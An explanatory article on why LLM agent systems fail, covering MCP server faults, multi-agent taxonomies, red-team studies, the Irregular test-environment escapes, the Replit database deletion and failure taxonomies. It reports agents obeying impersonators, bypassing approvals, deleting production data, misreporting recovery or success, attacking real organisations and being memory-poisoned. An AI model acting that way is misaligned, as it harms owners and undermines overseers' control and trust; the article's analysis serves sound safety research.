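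A confidence of 92.9% does not prove that drift caused the failures. The rule is based on labels that researchers assigned after reading each report, and the two labels overlap in meaning. A report that an installation failed because of incompatible versions will almost inevitably receive both. A third factor could also explain a rule. For example, projects with little testing might have both more drift and more failed installations. To show cause, researchers would need to change only the package version and check whether the failure appeared. Shah and colleagues describe their rules as patterns of co-occurrence, not causal relationships.

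A high lift can also mislead when it is based on very few cases. The researchers mention a strong association between failed authentication requests and fragile ways of renewing tokens, but give no counts for it. If only two of the 361 faults had this symptom, and the same two had this cause, the lift would be 1 / (2 / 361), or about 180, far higher than 4.2.

### Faults in MCP servers

The two studies of MCP servers focus on one part of the agent system. In one, Taraghi and colleagues classified 407 issues from projects that use MCP's Python software kit. They assigned 419 labels because some issues described several faults. Of these labels, 31.74% concerned the configuration between the server and its tools, 28.64% the configuration between the server and the host application, and 27.45% the setup of the server itself. The rest were documentation and general programming faults.

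Owotogbe and colleagues examined 833 discussion threads about faults in running MCP servers and sorted the faults into 11 categories and 27 subcategories. They selected projects with many fault reports, so their counts do not measure how common each fault is among MCP servers in general. The 55 developers they surveyed had encountered, on average, 20 of the 27 subcategories.

The three classifications overlap but divide the faults differently:

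| Problem | Shah and colleagues | Taraghi and colleagues | Owotogbe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in the wrong form | Input interpretation; tool invocation | Mainly server/tool configuration | Tool identification; tool execution |
| Changed or missing dependency | Dependency and environment management | Server, tool or host category, depending on where the fault arises | Outside the study's scope |
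| Failed or misleading result | Failure handling; input interpretation | Tool response handling | Tool result propagation |

The studies differ most in how they treat dependencies. Dependencies form the largest category in Shah and colleagues' study, but Owotogbe and colleagues set aside 489 threads about build and environment errors to study faults in running servers. Taraghi and colleagues keep dependency faults and classify them by where they arise or need fixing. A missing package belongs to the server's setup if the server can't start, but to the tool configuration if only one tool fails to load.

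Results returned by tools are a problem in all three studies. In the survey by Taraghi and colleagues, practitioners had encountered problems with handling tool responses more often than any other fault (66.67%). In these cases, the connection can fail even after the agent has found the right tool and called it correctly.

Some faults are specific to the protocol. A local MCP server can exchange messages with the host through its standard output, the channel where programs normally print text, but only valid protocol messages may appear there. Owotogbe and colleagues describe a server from the software company CircleCI that also printed ordinary command output on this channel, which interfered with message processing. A developer can therefore break the connection by printing a debugging message.

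### From a renamed field to a wrong refund

Suppose the customer paid €40 for order 1182 and has already received a €25 refund for a damaged item. The shop's database stores the €25 in a field called `refunded`. When the customer reports that the rest of the order never arrived, the agent should refund the remaining €15.

Overnight, the maintainers of the orders package release a new version for a newer database layout, in which the field is called `refunded_total`. The shop's configuration names no version, so the server starts with the new package the next morning. The shop's database still uses the old name. The new package contains this line of Python:

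```python
refunded = row.get("refunded_total", 0)
```

The line looks for `refunded_total` in the order's record and uses 0 if the field is missing. The programmer probably meant this for orders without a refund. Here it turns a schema mismatch into a false statement about the customer's account, and the server returns a normal result:

```json
{ "order_id": 1182, "paid_eur": 40, "refunded_eur": 0 }
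```

The model subtracts 0 from 40 and requests a refund of €40. The ask rule sends the request to a staff member, who sees a €40 refund for a €40 order and approves it. The refund tool pays it, and the customer has now received €65 for an order that cost €40.

In this chain the model calculates correctly and no permission is too broad. Leaving the package unpinned allowed the mismatch, the default value hid it, and the approval request gave the reviewer no reason to suspect a mistake. The refund tool could have rejected the request if it had checked the total refunded against the original payment.

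### What each safeguard would catch

Schema validation checks whether data has the required fields and types. Checking the agent's call would catch an order number written as "#1182", but checking the server's response would not have stopped the wrong refund, because 0 is a valid amount. Stopping it would have required validating the database record one step earlier, with `refunded_total` as a required field. Shah and colleagues recommend checks at several points, particularly after the model's output and before a tool call. The refund example suggests adding one wherever a server reads from another system.

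A contract test sends a known request to a tool and compares the answer with the expected one. If the shop kept a test order with a €25 refund and ran the test before using each new package version, the test would fail when the tool returned 0. It can also catch errors that schema validation misses, such as cents in place of euros or a shifted date, if someone thought to include them. A remote service can change an hour after the test has passed, so shops that depend on such services need to repeat the tests regularly. Taraghi and colleagues also recommend testing the whole path from host to server to tool, because a server that works on its developer's machine may fail under another host's settings.

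**Version pinning** would have prevented this refund, because the old package still matched the database. It would not have helped if the shop had renamed the field in its own database, or if a remote service had changed its interface. Pinning also delays bug and security fixes until somebody updates the version. It works best with contract tests, which show whether an update is safe to adopt.

Returning an explicit error would have required changing one line of the package. If the server reported a missing field instead of using 0, the agent would at least have a chance to stop and refer the case to a person. All five configurations succeeded in AgentCheck's scenarios with changed schemas, which suggests that agents can often handle such a message. Arize, however, describes agents that guess another field name or report success to the user anyway. It doesn't say how often this happens, and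 it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the example is a reason to have the harness block refunds after a failed lookup rather than leave the decision to the model.

Visible errors also make automatic recovery possible. When Mazumder and Lia had their weakest agent retry failed calls, its success in the timeout scenarios rose from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10. Retrying is fairly safe for a lookup but not for a refund, because the payment may have gone through before the connection timed out. Each refund request needs a unique identifier so that the tool can detect a repeat and avoid paying twice.

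None of the fixes that Mazumder and Lia tested helped much with stale data. The same agent still handled only 3 or 4 of the 10 scenarios correctly, because an old figure can have the right form and arrive without an error. A server can reduce this risk by including the time it last updated each record, so that the harness can reject records that are too old for the task.

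## Unclear responsibilities between agents, people and organisations

The package's maintainers, a developer at the shop or the staff member who approved the payment could have prevented the mistaken €40 refund, but each could reasonably assume that somebody else had checked. Agents that share a task can leave duties undone in the same way, as can an agent and the people who write to it, or companies that run an agent together.

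### When agents divide the work

In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one task and exchange messages. Each usually has its own instructions and prompt, so it has only the information that the others pass on. Suppose one of the shop's agents talks to the customer and another decides on refunds. The customer writes that half of order 1182 arrived, but the first agent reports only that the order is missing, so the second requests a full refund. No one compares the claim with the delivery record if neither agent's instructions include that check.

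In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for failures in 1,642 traces (records of complete runs) from seven frameworks. Human experts first developed a list of 14 failure modes from 150 traces. They agreed closely on how to apply it, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model then labelled the full set. Its agreement with the experts was somewhat lower, at 0.77.

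| Category | Share of failures | Most common modes |
|---|---:|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%); not recognising when to stop (12.4%); disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against the stated reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%); not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Task verification | 24% | Incorrect verification (9.1%); missing or incomplete verification (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

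These are shares of the failures found, so they do not measure how often a system fails. They also changed as the dataset grew, though the order of the categories stayed the same. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites shares of 42%, 37% and 21% from an earlier version based on about 200 traces.

Handovers and checks between agents can fail in simple ways. In one of Cemri and colleagues' examples, an agent operating a phone app found that the login required a phone number but did not tell the supervising agent, which had supplied an email address. The supervisor did not ask, and the login failed. Another agent, assigned to verify a chess program, checked that the code compiled but not that the program followed the rules of chess.

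Only some of the 14 failure modes concern unclear duties. An agent may repeat a step because its model is weak, even if its instructions are clear. A narrower count would include disobeying a role, not asking for clarification, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and the two kinds of faulty verification. These make up about 28% of the failures, and some of them are probably model errors too.

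Changing the division of work gives better evidence that it matters. Cemri and colleagues modified ChatDev, a system in which agents play the roles of a software company's staff. Clearer role descriptions raised the success rate on programming tasks by 9.4 percentage points, and adding a check of the program against the overall goal raised it by 15.6 points. This meets the test for an assembly flaw, because a different arrangement did better with the same model and tasks. However, the experiment covered only one system and a small set of tasks, and many runs still failed after either change.

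Later work partly supports the categories. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined three failures in forecasting. In the first, agents that criticised each other's estimates abandoned a correct minority view. In the second, later agents in a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had found real evidence. Both fit the classification, but the third, in which the agents settled on a midpoint, matched no single mode cleanly. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* objects that the classification focuses on design mistakes, such as ambiguous prompts, and must be combined with a separate account of failures that produce no visible error.

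*MASLab* (2025) presents a shared codebase for comparing multi-agent methods and analyses one unusually poor result, from the AgentVerse system running on a fairly small model. Format errors made up 53% of the failures on a set of exam questions and 57% on a set of mathematics problems. Clearer roles would not have prevented these errors, but checking the format of each message might have. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because its causes can interact. If so, each category's share of failures depends partly on how researchers count them.

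### Whose instructions count

Failures also occur between agents and the people who instruct them. The shop's customers may ask about their own orders, but only the shop may change its refund policy. Messages from both reach the model as text in the prompt, and the wording alone does not prove who sent them.

In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested how agents handle unclear responsibilities. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to messaging services, memory and tools. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to Discord and unrestricted shell access. Four ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

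The study defines an agent's owner as the person who sets it up, controls its environment and can change or revoke its permissions. Anyone else who talks to it is a non-owner. The agents carried out most requests from non-owners unless a request looked openly harmful. In one case, a researcher complained about a lost email and said time was short. The agent sent him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the contents of nine. Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number but then disclosed the whole email that contained it. The refusal evidently depended on how the request looked rather than whether the person had a right to the information.

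Obeying a non-owner could also damage the owner's property. One researcher asked an agent to delete an email that contained a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole mail setup. It asked her twice for confirmation, instead of asking the owner, and she approved. The agent lost its access to email and the owner had to reinstall the software, but the secret message was still on the mail provider's server.

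A researcher impersonated an agent's owner by changing his Discord display name to the owner's. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent compared the permanent user ID and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name. It then deleted its own memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access on the researcher's instructions. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent ID to the agent's instructions. This would help, but the model would still have to compare the IDs each time. The check would not depend on the model if the harness did it before passing on an administrative request.

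The agents also took rules from documents that their owners did not control. One agent wrote a "constitution" for its chat server with a non-owner, who could edit the text afterwards. He added instructions, and the agent at first refused about half of them. After he reworded them, it eventually complied in every case. It removed members from the server and tried to persuade other agents to shut down.

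An attentive owner could stop some of this. A researcher spent over an hour pressing one agent to leave its server. The agent said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to filter messages and kept replying. When the owner told it to stay, it immediately dropped the plan to leave.

The agents resisted other attempts, refusing to forge an email's sender, alter stored emails directly or spread hidden instructions to other agents. Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not estimate how often failures occur. They also deliberately ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting several people use the same agent. The study shows that a capable model does not reliably work out whom to obey when the harness leaves the question to it, but provides little evidence of how often that happens in a carefully configured system.

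### Security tests that reached real companies

Each agent in that study had an identifiable owner. It is harder to tell who is responsible when two companies run an agent together. Several AI developers did this with Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking abilities before release. In a typical test, the model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The test is safe only if the model cannot reach real computers.

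Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from Irregular's test environment, or while interacting with it, and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompt had told the models that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Anthropic says that access was available because of a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, and that neither company knew it was available.

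#### Who was supposed to isolate the test?

In their statements, neither company says who was responsible for closing the connection or confirming that it was closed. Irregular built the environment, and its *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, says that internet access was "unintentionally made available". It adds that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access, so a customer could not assume that every test was offline. Anthropic told the models that there was no access, and it acknowledges that carefully validating every connection beforehand would have helped. Either company could have discovered the problem on its own.

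The open connection became more dangerous because Irregular had invented a company name for one test that happened to match a real web domain. Irregular says that it normally checks for such matches and attributes this one to human error. It also says that the model's instructions included the internal addresses where the target could be found, while Anthropic says that the prompt set no limits on where to look. Both accounts can be true, since the prompt could list the correct addresses without forbidding others.

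#### Who was supposed to watch it?

Anthropic says that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner. The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a different test. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the next day.

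Irregular explains that the logs were hard to monitor because models in these tests are supposed to attack things, so ordinary security software raises alarms about legitimate behaviour, and because the incidents usually began hundreds of turns into a run. The incidents were also rare. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Despite these difficulties, the speed of Anthropic's review suggests that the bigger problem was that nobody had been looking for this kind of event. In *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that a later, much larger search had brought the total to four, all in environments from the same partner.

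#### What the other parties have said

OpenAI similarly says that its own tests with Irregular were meant to be isolated, but that a misconfiguration allowed access to the internet. Meta confirmed Irregular's involvement in early August and, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), also pointed to a misconfiguration. Google was the last to disclose the problem. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four companies in late July, but each disclosed the matter separately.

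Irregular says the disclosures all concern one underlying issue, which it has fixed. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company declined to say whether the flaw had affected other clients. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular's later report did not give a total number of incidents either. Irregular says it timed that report to follow its customers' own announcements. This was considerate towards the customers, but it meant the public learned of a shared flaw one company at a time.

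Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) placed the misconfiguration "inside a third-party evaluation environment". The statements are compatible, because a company can agree to fix a fault that arose elsewhere. But outsiders cannot tell from them who had agreed to do what before the test.

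Not every incident of that summer belongs here. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in its tests, and some of them took unauthorised actions. Everyone knew about that access, and the failure was in limiting it. ComplexDiscovery warns against treating the cases as repeats of the same escape.

The models' behaviour also contributed. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that its target was real, whereas a newer research model stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of the model's alignment. The evidence broadly supports this view, since none of the models could have reached a real company without the open connection, although the view is also convenient for a company that sells models. In September, Anthropic reported that in a follow-up test in a simulated copy of one scenario, two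 newer models took harmful actions less often than their predecessor, but still at rates the company called concerning.

### What a usable assignment of duties contains

After the incidents, Irregular announced that it would work with customers to document the setup and assumptions of each test. Such a document is useful if it attaches a name to each part of the system. For the shop's support agent, it could look like this:

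| Part | Owner | Decides | Can stop it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Head of customer service | Its tasks and whose instructions it follows | Ending its sessions and blocking new ones |
| Database password | Database administrator | The account's rights and the renewal date | Revoking the password |
| Orders package | Shop developer | Which version runs, and after which tests | Returning to the previous version |
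| Refund tool | Finance manager | Limits and approvals | Disabling refunds |

The credential and the tools need separate owners because they can outlast the agent or serve several agents at once. With this list, the developer would have been responsible for testing the new orders package before it produced the wrong refund. If two companies run a test together, the document also has to name the person who confirms the isolation before each run and the person who reads the logs during it.

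Somebody must be able to stop the agent without its cooperation. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it first saw signs of the problem, which required someone with the authority to halt them. Ending the conversation may not be enough. When Shapira and colleagues asked an agent to monitor a file, it started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. Fully stopping an agent therefore includes ending such programs and scheduled tasks, and revoking the agent's credentials.

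#### Records that allow reconstruction

Finding out afterwards who neglected a duty requires records. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe the result of a sound investigation as a set of five elements:

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

Here *s* is the action, *c* the context in which it happened, *ν* the verdict on whether it complied with a policy, *r* the chain of responsibility, and *σ* the protection of the record against later changes. For the wrong refund, *s* would be the payment of €40 for order 1182. The context would include the lookup that returned 0 and a staff member's approval. The chain would run from the customer's request through the agent and the orders server to the refund tool, with the approval in between.

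The verdict *ν* can also be undecidable. Suppose the shop's policy is that a member of staff must approve every refund, but the log has no field for approvals. Nobody can then tell from the log whether a refund complied with the policy, whatever other details it contains. Nian and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant records contain, nobody can tell from those records whether anyone broke it. The shop therefore has to go through its rules to decide which fields to log before anything goes wrong.

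The weakest level of protection for *σ* is an ordinary database table that anyone with access can edit. A stronger level links the entries with hashes, short codes computed from an entry's contents, so that changing one entry breaks the links after it. Digital signatures let an outsider check the record without trusting the system that produced it. In Nian and colleagues' test, checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. This delay is a weak reason not to keep records. Storing customers' data in them does raise privacy problems.

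#### Does naming an owner change anything?

Listing who is responsible for an agent does not limit what it can do. Every agent in *Agents of Chaos* had an owner and still obeyed other people. Irregular had a procedure for checking invented names, but it missed one that was real. Deciding whether PocketOS or Railway was to blame for the deleted database would not have narrowed the token's permissions.

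In 2025, Amazon's agent Kiro was working on a bug using elevated access inherited from an engineer. Changes to production required two people to sign off, but the agent bypassed this step and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The duty to approve was clear, but the inherited access allowed the agent to make the change without approval. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include this case in their analysis of 695 publicly reported incidents, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They relied on published reports, not on Amazon's logs. More generally, they conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation deploys the agent as well as on the model.

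The sceptics are right that blocking outgoing connections would have kept the test models away from real companies, whoever was responsible for the environment. But somebody has to choose such a limit and keep it up to date. Some of Irregular's tests need the internet and others don't, so no single setting suits them all. Irregular also points out that new web domains appear constantly. A name that was fictional when an engineer wrote the test may belong to a real company by the time a model runs it. A named owner is useful if that person has to check the limit before each run and can cancel the run if the check fails.

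## How taxonomies of agent failures are built

A taxonomy of agent failures is a set of named categories with rules for assigning cases to them. It helps people identify what kind of failure occurred, which they must do before the person responsible for that part of the system can repair it. The taxonomy also affects failure counts, because the number of misconfigurations depends on which cases the definition of that category covers.

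### The Replit database deletion

Replit sells a platform on which an AI agent writes and runs software for its users. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying it out and posting about it. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the production system. According to SFist (2025), the agent had also been instructed to show all proposed changes before making them.

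When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had run commands without permission and had "panicked" when queries came back empty. Like the PocketOS agent's "confession", this account is weak evidence of the cause. Tom's Hardware adds that the agent rated the event 95 out of 100 as a data catastrophe, although the data turned out to be recoverable.

The agent had told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, making a rollback to an earlier saved state impossible. On 18 July he wrote, in a post that LatestLY reproduces, that the rollback had worked after all. According to Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, a rollback includes database changes. Fortune describes the recovery as manual. Lemkin might have lost the data permanently if he had relied on the agent's answer.

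Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and said this should never be possible. The company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code. Separate databases would have confined the same command to test data while still letting the agent do its work, so this was an assembly failure regardless of why the model issued the command.

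OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public database, attributes permanent data loss to the agent and says that the agent fabricated data to cover up the error. The summary on the page is labeled as AI-generated. Lemkin's post contradicts the claim that the loss was permanent, although a temporary loss can also cause harm.

### Working upward from cases

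One way to build a taxonomy is to collect reports and group them without fixing the categories in advance. Shah and colleagues derived their 34 fault types in this way, through three kinds of coding:

- *Open coding* attaches a short description to the evidence in each report, such as "dependency version conflict".
- *Axial coding* looks for connections between these descriptions and groups them. For example, faults in model settings and in the handling of API tokens both became problems of integrating the language model.
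- *Selective coding* arranges the groups under a few broad headings, here the main components of an agent system.

Two researchers worked through the 385 faults in batches of 25. After each batch they met to settle unclear cases and adjust their guidelines.

The Replit case could go through the same steps. Open coding might label it "agent deletes live data during a freeze" and label the PocketOS case "agent in staging deletes production volume". Axial coding could group the two as cases where an agent reaches production from a test environment, and selective coding could place that group under permissions.

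This method keeps the categories close to real events, but it tends to miss silent failures and failures at companies that don't publish their problems. Grouping the failures also takes judgement. Another researcher might have grouped the Replit case with other failures in which an agent ignored an instruction.

### Cohen's kappa

To find out how much the result depends on the person doing the coding, researchers have two people label the same cases independently. The share of matching labels can be misleading, because two coders who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

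*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of cases on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each coder assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did.

Suppose two coders sort 100 failures by whether the main cause was the assembly or the model:

| | Coder B: assembly | Coder B: model | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Coder A: assembly** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
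| **Coder A: model** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The coders agree on 40 + 30 = 70 cases, so *p*ₒ is 0.70. By chance, both would choose "assembly" in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of cases and "model" in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, so *p*ₑ is 0.50. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means the coders achieved 40% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

Shah and colleagues used kappa to measure agreement between two annotators who decided which of 47 candidate repositories were agent projects. Kappa was 0.32 in the first round and rose to 0.83 in the second, after the annotators discussed their disagreements and refined the criteria. This suggests that the original criteria were too vague and that two people could apply the refined ones consistently.

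The improvement may have involved only a few repositories. The final dataset contained 40 repositories. If each annotator had accepted 40 of the 47 in both rounds, agreement on 39 would give a kappa of 0.33, and agreement on 45 would give 0.83. When one label is much more common than the other, chance agreement is high, so a few more agreements can raise kappa substantially.

The score also measures agreement on which projects to study, so it is not evidence that two people would assign the same fault types to the 385 cases. If the second round covered the same repositories, some of the improvement could come from the coders having just discussed them. The criteria could be wrong even with high agreement, since two coders can share a mistaken idea of what an agent is.

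### Four labels for each failure

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) also built the taxonomy in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* from the bottom up, but they used two kinds of evidence. They drew up an initial list of types from 397 failure records in research papers, merging labels that described the same mechanism and splitting similar-looking failures that had different causes, warning signs or remedies. They then applied the list to 1,196 failures from 229 GitHub repositories, added a type when a mechanism that fit no existing type recurred, and reviewed the earlier records after each change.

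The finished taxonomy has 65 types in 16 families, and each failure receives four labels:

- the *source*, meaning where responsibility mainly lies: with the agent, with outside conditions or with both
- the *type*, such as tool misuse
- the *stage* of the work, from conditions inherited from training to the final answer
- the *capability* involved, such as reasoning or carrying out actions

The source label matters because the same symptom can have different causes. A tool call can fail because the agent invented an argument, which makes the agent the source, or because the service was down when the agent sent a valid request, which puts the source outside the agent. If the tool returns malformed data and the agent doesn't check it, the tool and the agent may both have contributed.

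The two kinds of evidence produced very different profiles:

| Share of records | Research papers | GitHub |
|---|---:|---:|
| Failure of an external tool or API | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| Tool misuse by the agent | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Misinterpretation of what the agent perceives | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Planning failure | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Any failure during step-by-step execution | 30.7% | 77.3% |

Li and colleagues do not conclude that researchers study the wrong problems. Developers can easily report a failure that produces an error message, but a poor plan may leave them with nothing to report. The contrast between the papers and the bug reports remained when Li and colleagues excluded the ten largest repositories and when they limited the papers to empirical studies of agents. However, those checks cannot distinguish how often failures occur from how often developers report them.

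On GitHub, 51.7% of the failures came from the agent, 47.5% from outside conditions and only 0.8% from both. The last figure seems low given how often a model error combines with a weakness in how the system was put together. The method probably explains part of it, because the researchers split each report into single faults before labelling them. The Replit case, for example, could be split into an agent that ignored the freeze, a platform that did not separate its databases and an agent that gave a false answer about recovery, none of which would be labelled as having both sources.

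"Outside conditions" is also broad enough to cover both a supplier's outage and a credential that the owner set up wrongly, so the 47.5% does not measure misconfiguration.

### Working downward from threats

Experts can also begin with the parts of a system and ask how each might fail or how an attacker might abuse it. OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of software security risks, published *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. Hundreds of experts contributed, and the entries respond to incidents that had already happened (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). Experts still used their judgement to choose the ten risks and decide how to divide them.

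Only some entries assume an attacker. The last column below is inferred from the short descriptions in that launch post and in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

| Entry | What happens | Attacker presupposed? |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Malicious content changes what the agent pursues | Yes |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | An unclear prompt, excess privilege or poisoned input leads the agent to misuse a legitimate tool | No |
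| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent reuses, extends or leaks access it inherited | No |
| ASI04 Supply chain vulnerabilities | A compromised tool, prompt or plugin changes the agent's behaviour | Yes |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run harmful code | Usually |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Planted content affects later behaviour | Yes |
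| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | Yes |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps | No |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve a harmful action | No |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent conceals its actions or acts on its own | No |

Half of the entries therefore cover failures that can happen without an attacker, though some of the classifications are debatable. For example, an insecure channel between agents could also carry a message that was garbled by accident.

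Microsoft had published a longer taxonomy in April 2025. Its AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, conducted a failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways a system could fail and the consequences of each. Microsoft describes three sources: the team's own tests of the company's agents, reviews by other departments, and interviews with outside practitioners. The result, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, divides 27 failure modes along two lines:

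| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| **New with agents** | 4 modes, such as putting a goal ahead of users' safety | 6 modes, such as an impostor agent joining the system |
| **Known from other AI systems** | 7 modes, such as misinterpreted instructions | 10 modes, such as incorrect permissions |

Microsoft defines a security failure as one that results in a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The company therefore classes incorrect permissions, insufficient isolation and excessive agency as security failures, even though none of them needs an attacker. The security column includes many of the taxonomy's assembly failures as well as attacks.

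Building a taxonomy from the top down can identify a failure before anyone reports it. In one of Microsoft's hypothetical scenarios, an agent that must keep adding entries to a database runs low on storage and deletes all existing entries to make room. Replit's agent deleted a database about three months after Microsoft described this scenario, though apparently for a different reason.

#### What a year of red teaming added

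In June 2026 the team revised the taxonomy. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* calls the first version largely forward-looking and says that a year of tests on deployed agents had confirmed some of its predictions and falsified others. The spread of OpenClaw, MCP and agents that operate graphical interfaces had also exposed gaps. The revision added seven failure modes:

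- *Supply chain compromise*: a plugin, prompt template or other outside component brings in harmful instructions.
- *Goal hijacking*: instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal.
- *Inter-agent trust escalation*: a compromised agent claims rights it does not have, and the coordinating agent fails to check.
- *Visual attacks*: a screen contains instructions that the agent can read but a person would not notice, for example in tiny text.
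- *Session contamination*: material from early in a session biases later steps.
- *MCP and plugin abuse*: for example, a malicious server overrides the behaviour of a trusted one.
- *Capability disclosure*: the agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules.

The first six describe something an attacker does, and the seventh matters mainly because it helps an attacker prepare. One would expect this from a red team, whose members try to break in. They can find that an approval step is easy to bypass, which was the weakness they exploited most consistently, but they are much less likely to find that an ordinary request fails because somebody renamed a field. Microsoft also gives no counts, only descriptions such as "very high frequency".

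Neither OWASP's ten entries nor Microsoft's taxonomy has a category for a changed package or mismatched data formats, although these account for half of the root causes in Shah and colleagues' sample. The similarity between the two lists does not independently confirm that they cover the right risks. Leaders of Microsoft's red team sat on OWASP's review board, and Microsoft says the team helped shape OWASP's list. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say Microsoft's failure modes refer to earlier OWASP work.

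Even failures in a category named for an attack can depend on how someone set up the agent. Bryan and colleagues tested memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants an instruction in the agent's stored notes. They sent an email assistant a message asking it to forward future correspondence about code to an outside address. The assistant did so in 4 of 10 cases. They then changed its instructions to encourage it to check its memory before replying, and the attack's success rate rose above 80%. An owner might make the same change to get better-informed replies.

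### Causes in a chain

Ezell and colleagues based their framework on methods for investigating accidents. Aviation investigators use a scheme that covers organisational influences, supervision, the conditions before an unsafe act, and the act itself. The framework for agents also treats an incident as the end of a chain, so one event can involve system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors include the code around the model. Contextual factors include outdated libraries, unavailable services and excessive tool access. Cognitive errors are observable mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. They are closest to the harm but arise from the other two groups.

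These labels are hypotheses, and the framework links each group to the records that could test them. For example, knowing which version of a tool the agent used can help establish a contextual factor, and logs from the surrounding code can reveal a system factor.

### One deletion under four schemes

OWASP chose its own label for the Replit case. The other classifications below come from applying each scheme's definitions to what Lemkin and Replit made public.

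| Scheme | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Rogue agents (ASI10) | The launch post names the "Replit meltdown" as its example |
| Microsoft | Insufficient isolation; incorrect permissions | An agent in development could delete production data |
| Li and colleagues | Mixed source; execution stage | The agent ignored the freeze, and the platform let the command through |
| Ezell and colleagues | Contextual: excessive tool access; system: surrounding code; cognitive: decision-making | Nothing outside the model enforced the freeze, and the model chose a destructive command |

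These labels emphasise different parts of the event, and none is plainly wrong. OWASP's choice is the most open to question, because at least one other entry on its own list, tool misuse, also fits. That entry includes harm from excess privilege, a reading that Masad's statement directly supports. The "rogue" label relies more on the agent's behaviour, and much of the public evidence about that is the agent's own replies.

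### How the coding rule changes the totals

Suppose the shop's support agent fails to look up an order ten times in a month. Five lookups fail after an unpinned package changes, three because the agent invents an order number and two because the database password has expired. The totals then depend on what each label records:

| Coded by | Result |
|---|---|
| Symptom | Failed lookup: 10 |
| Root cause | Changed package: 5; invented order number: 3; expired password: 2 |
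| Responsible party | Shop: 7; agent: 3 |

The last row is based on the assumption that the shop should have pinned the package. Somebody who blames the maintainers for an incompatible release would attribute five failures to them, three to the agent and two to the shop. The largest category changes even though the ten events are the same.

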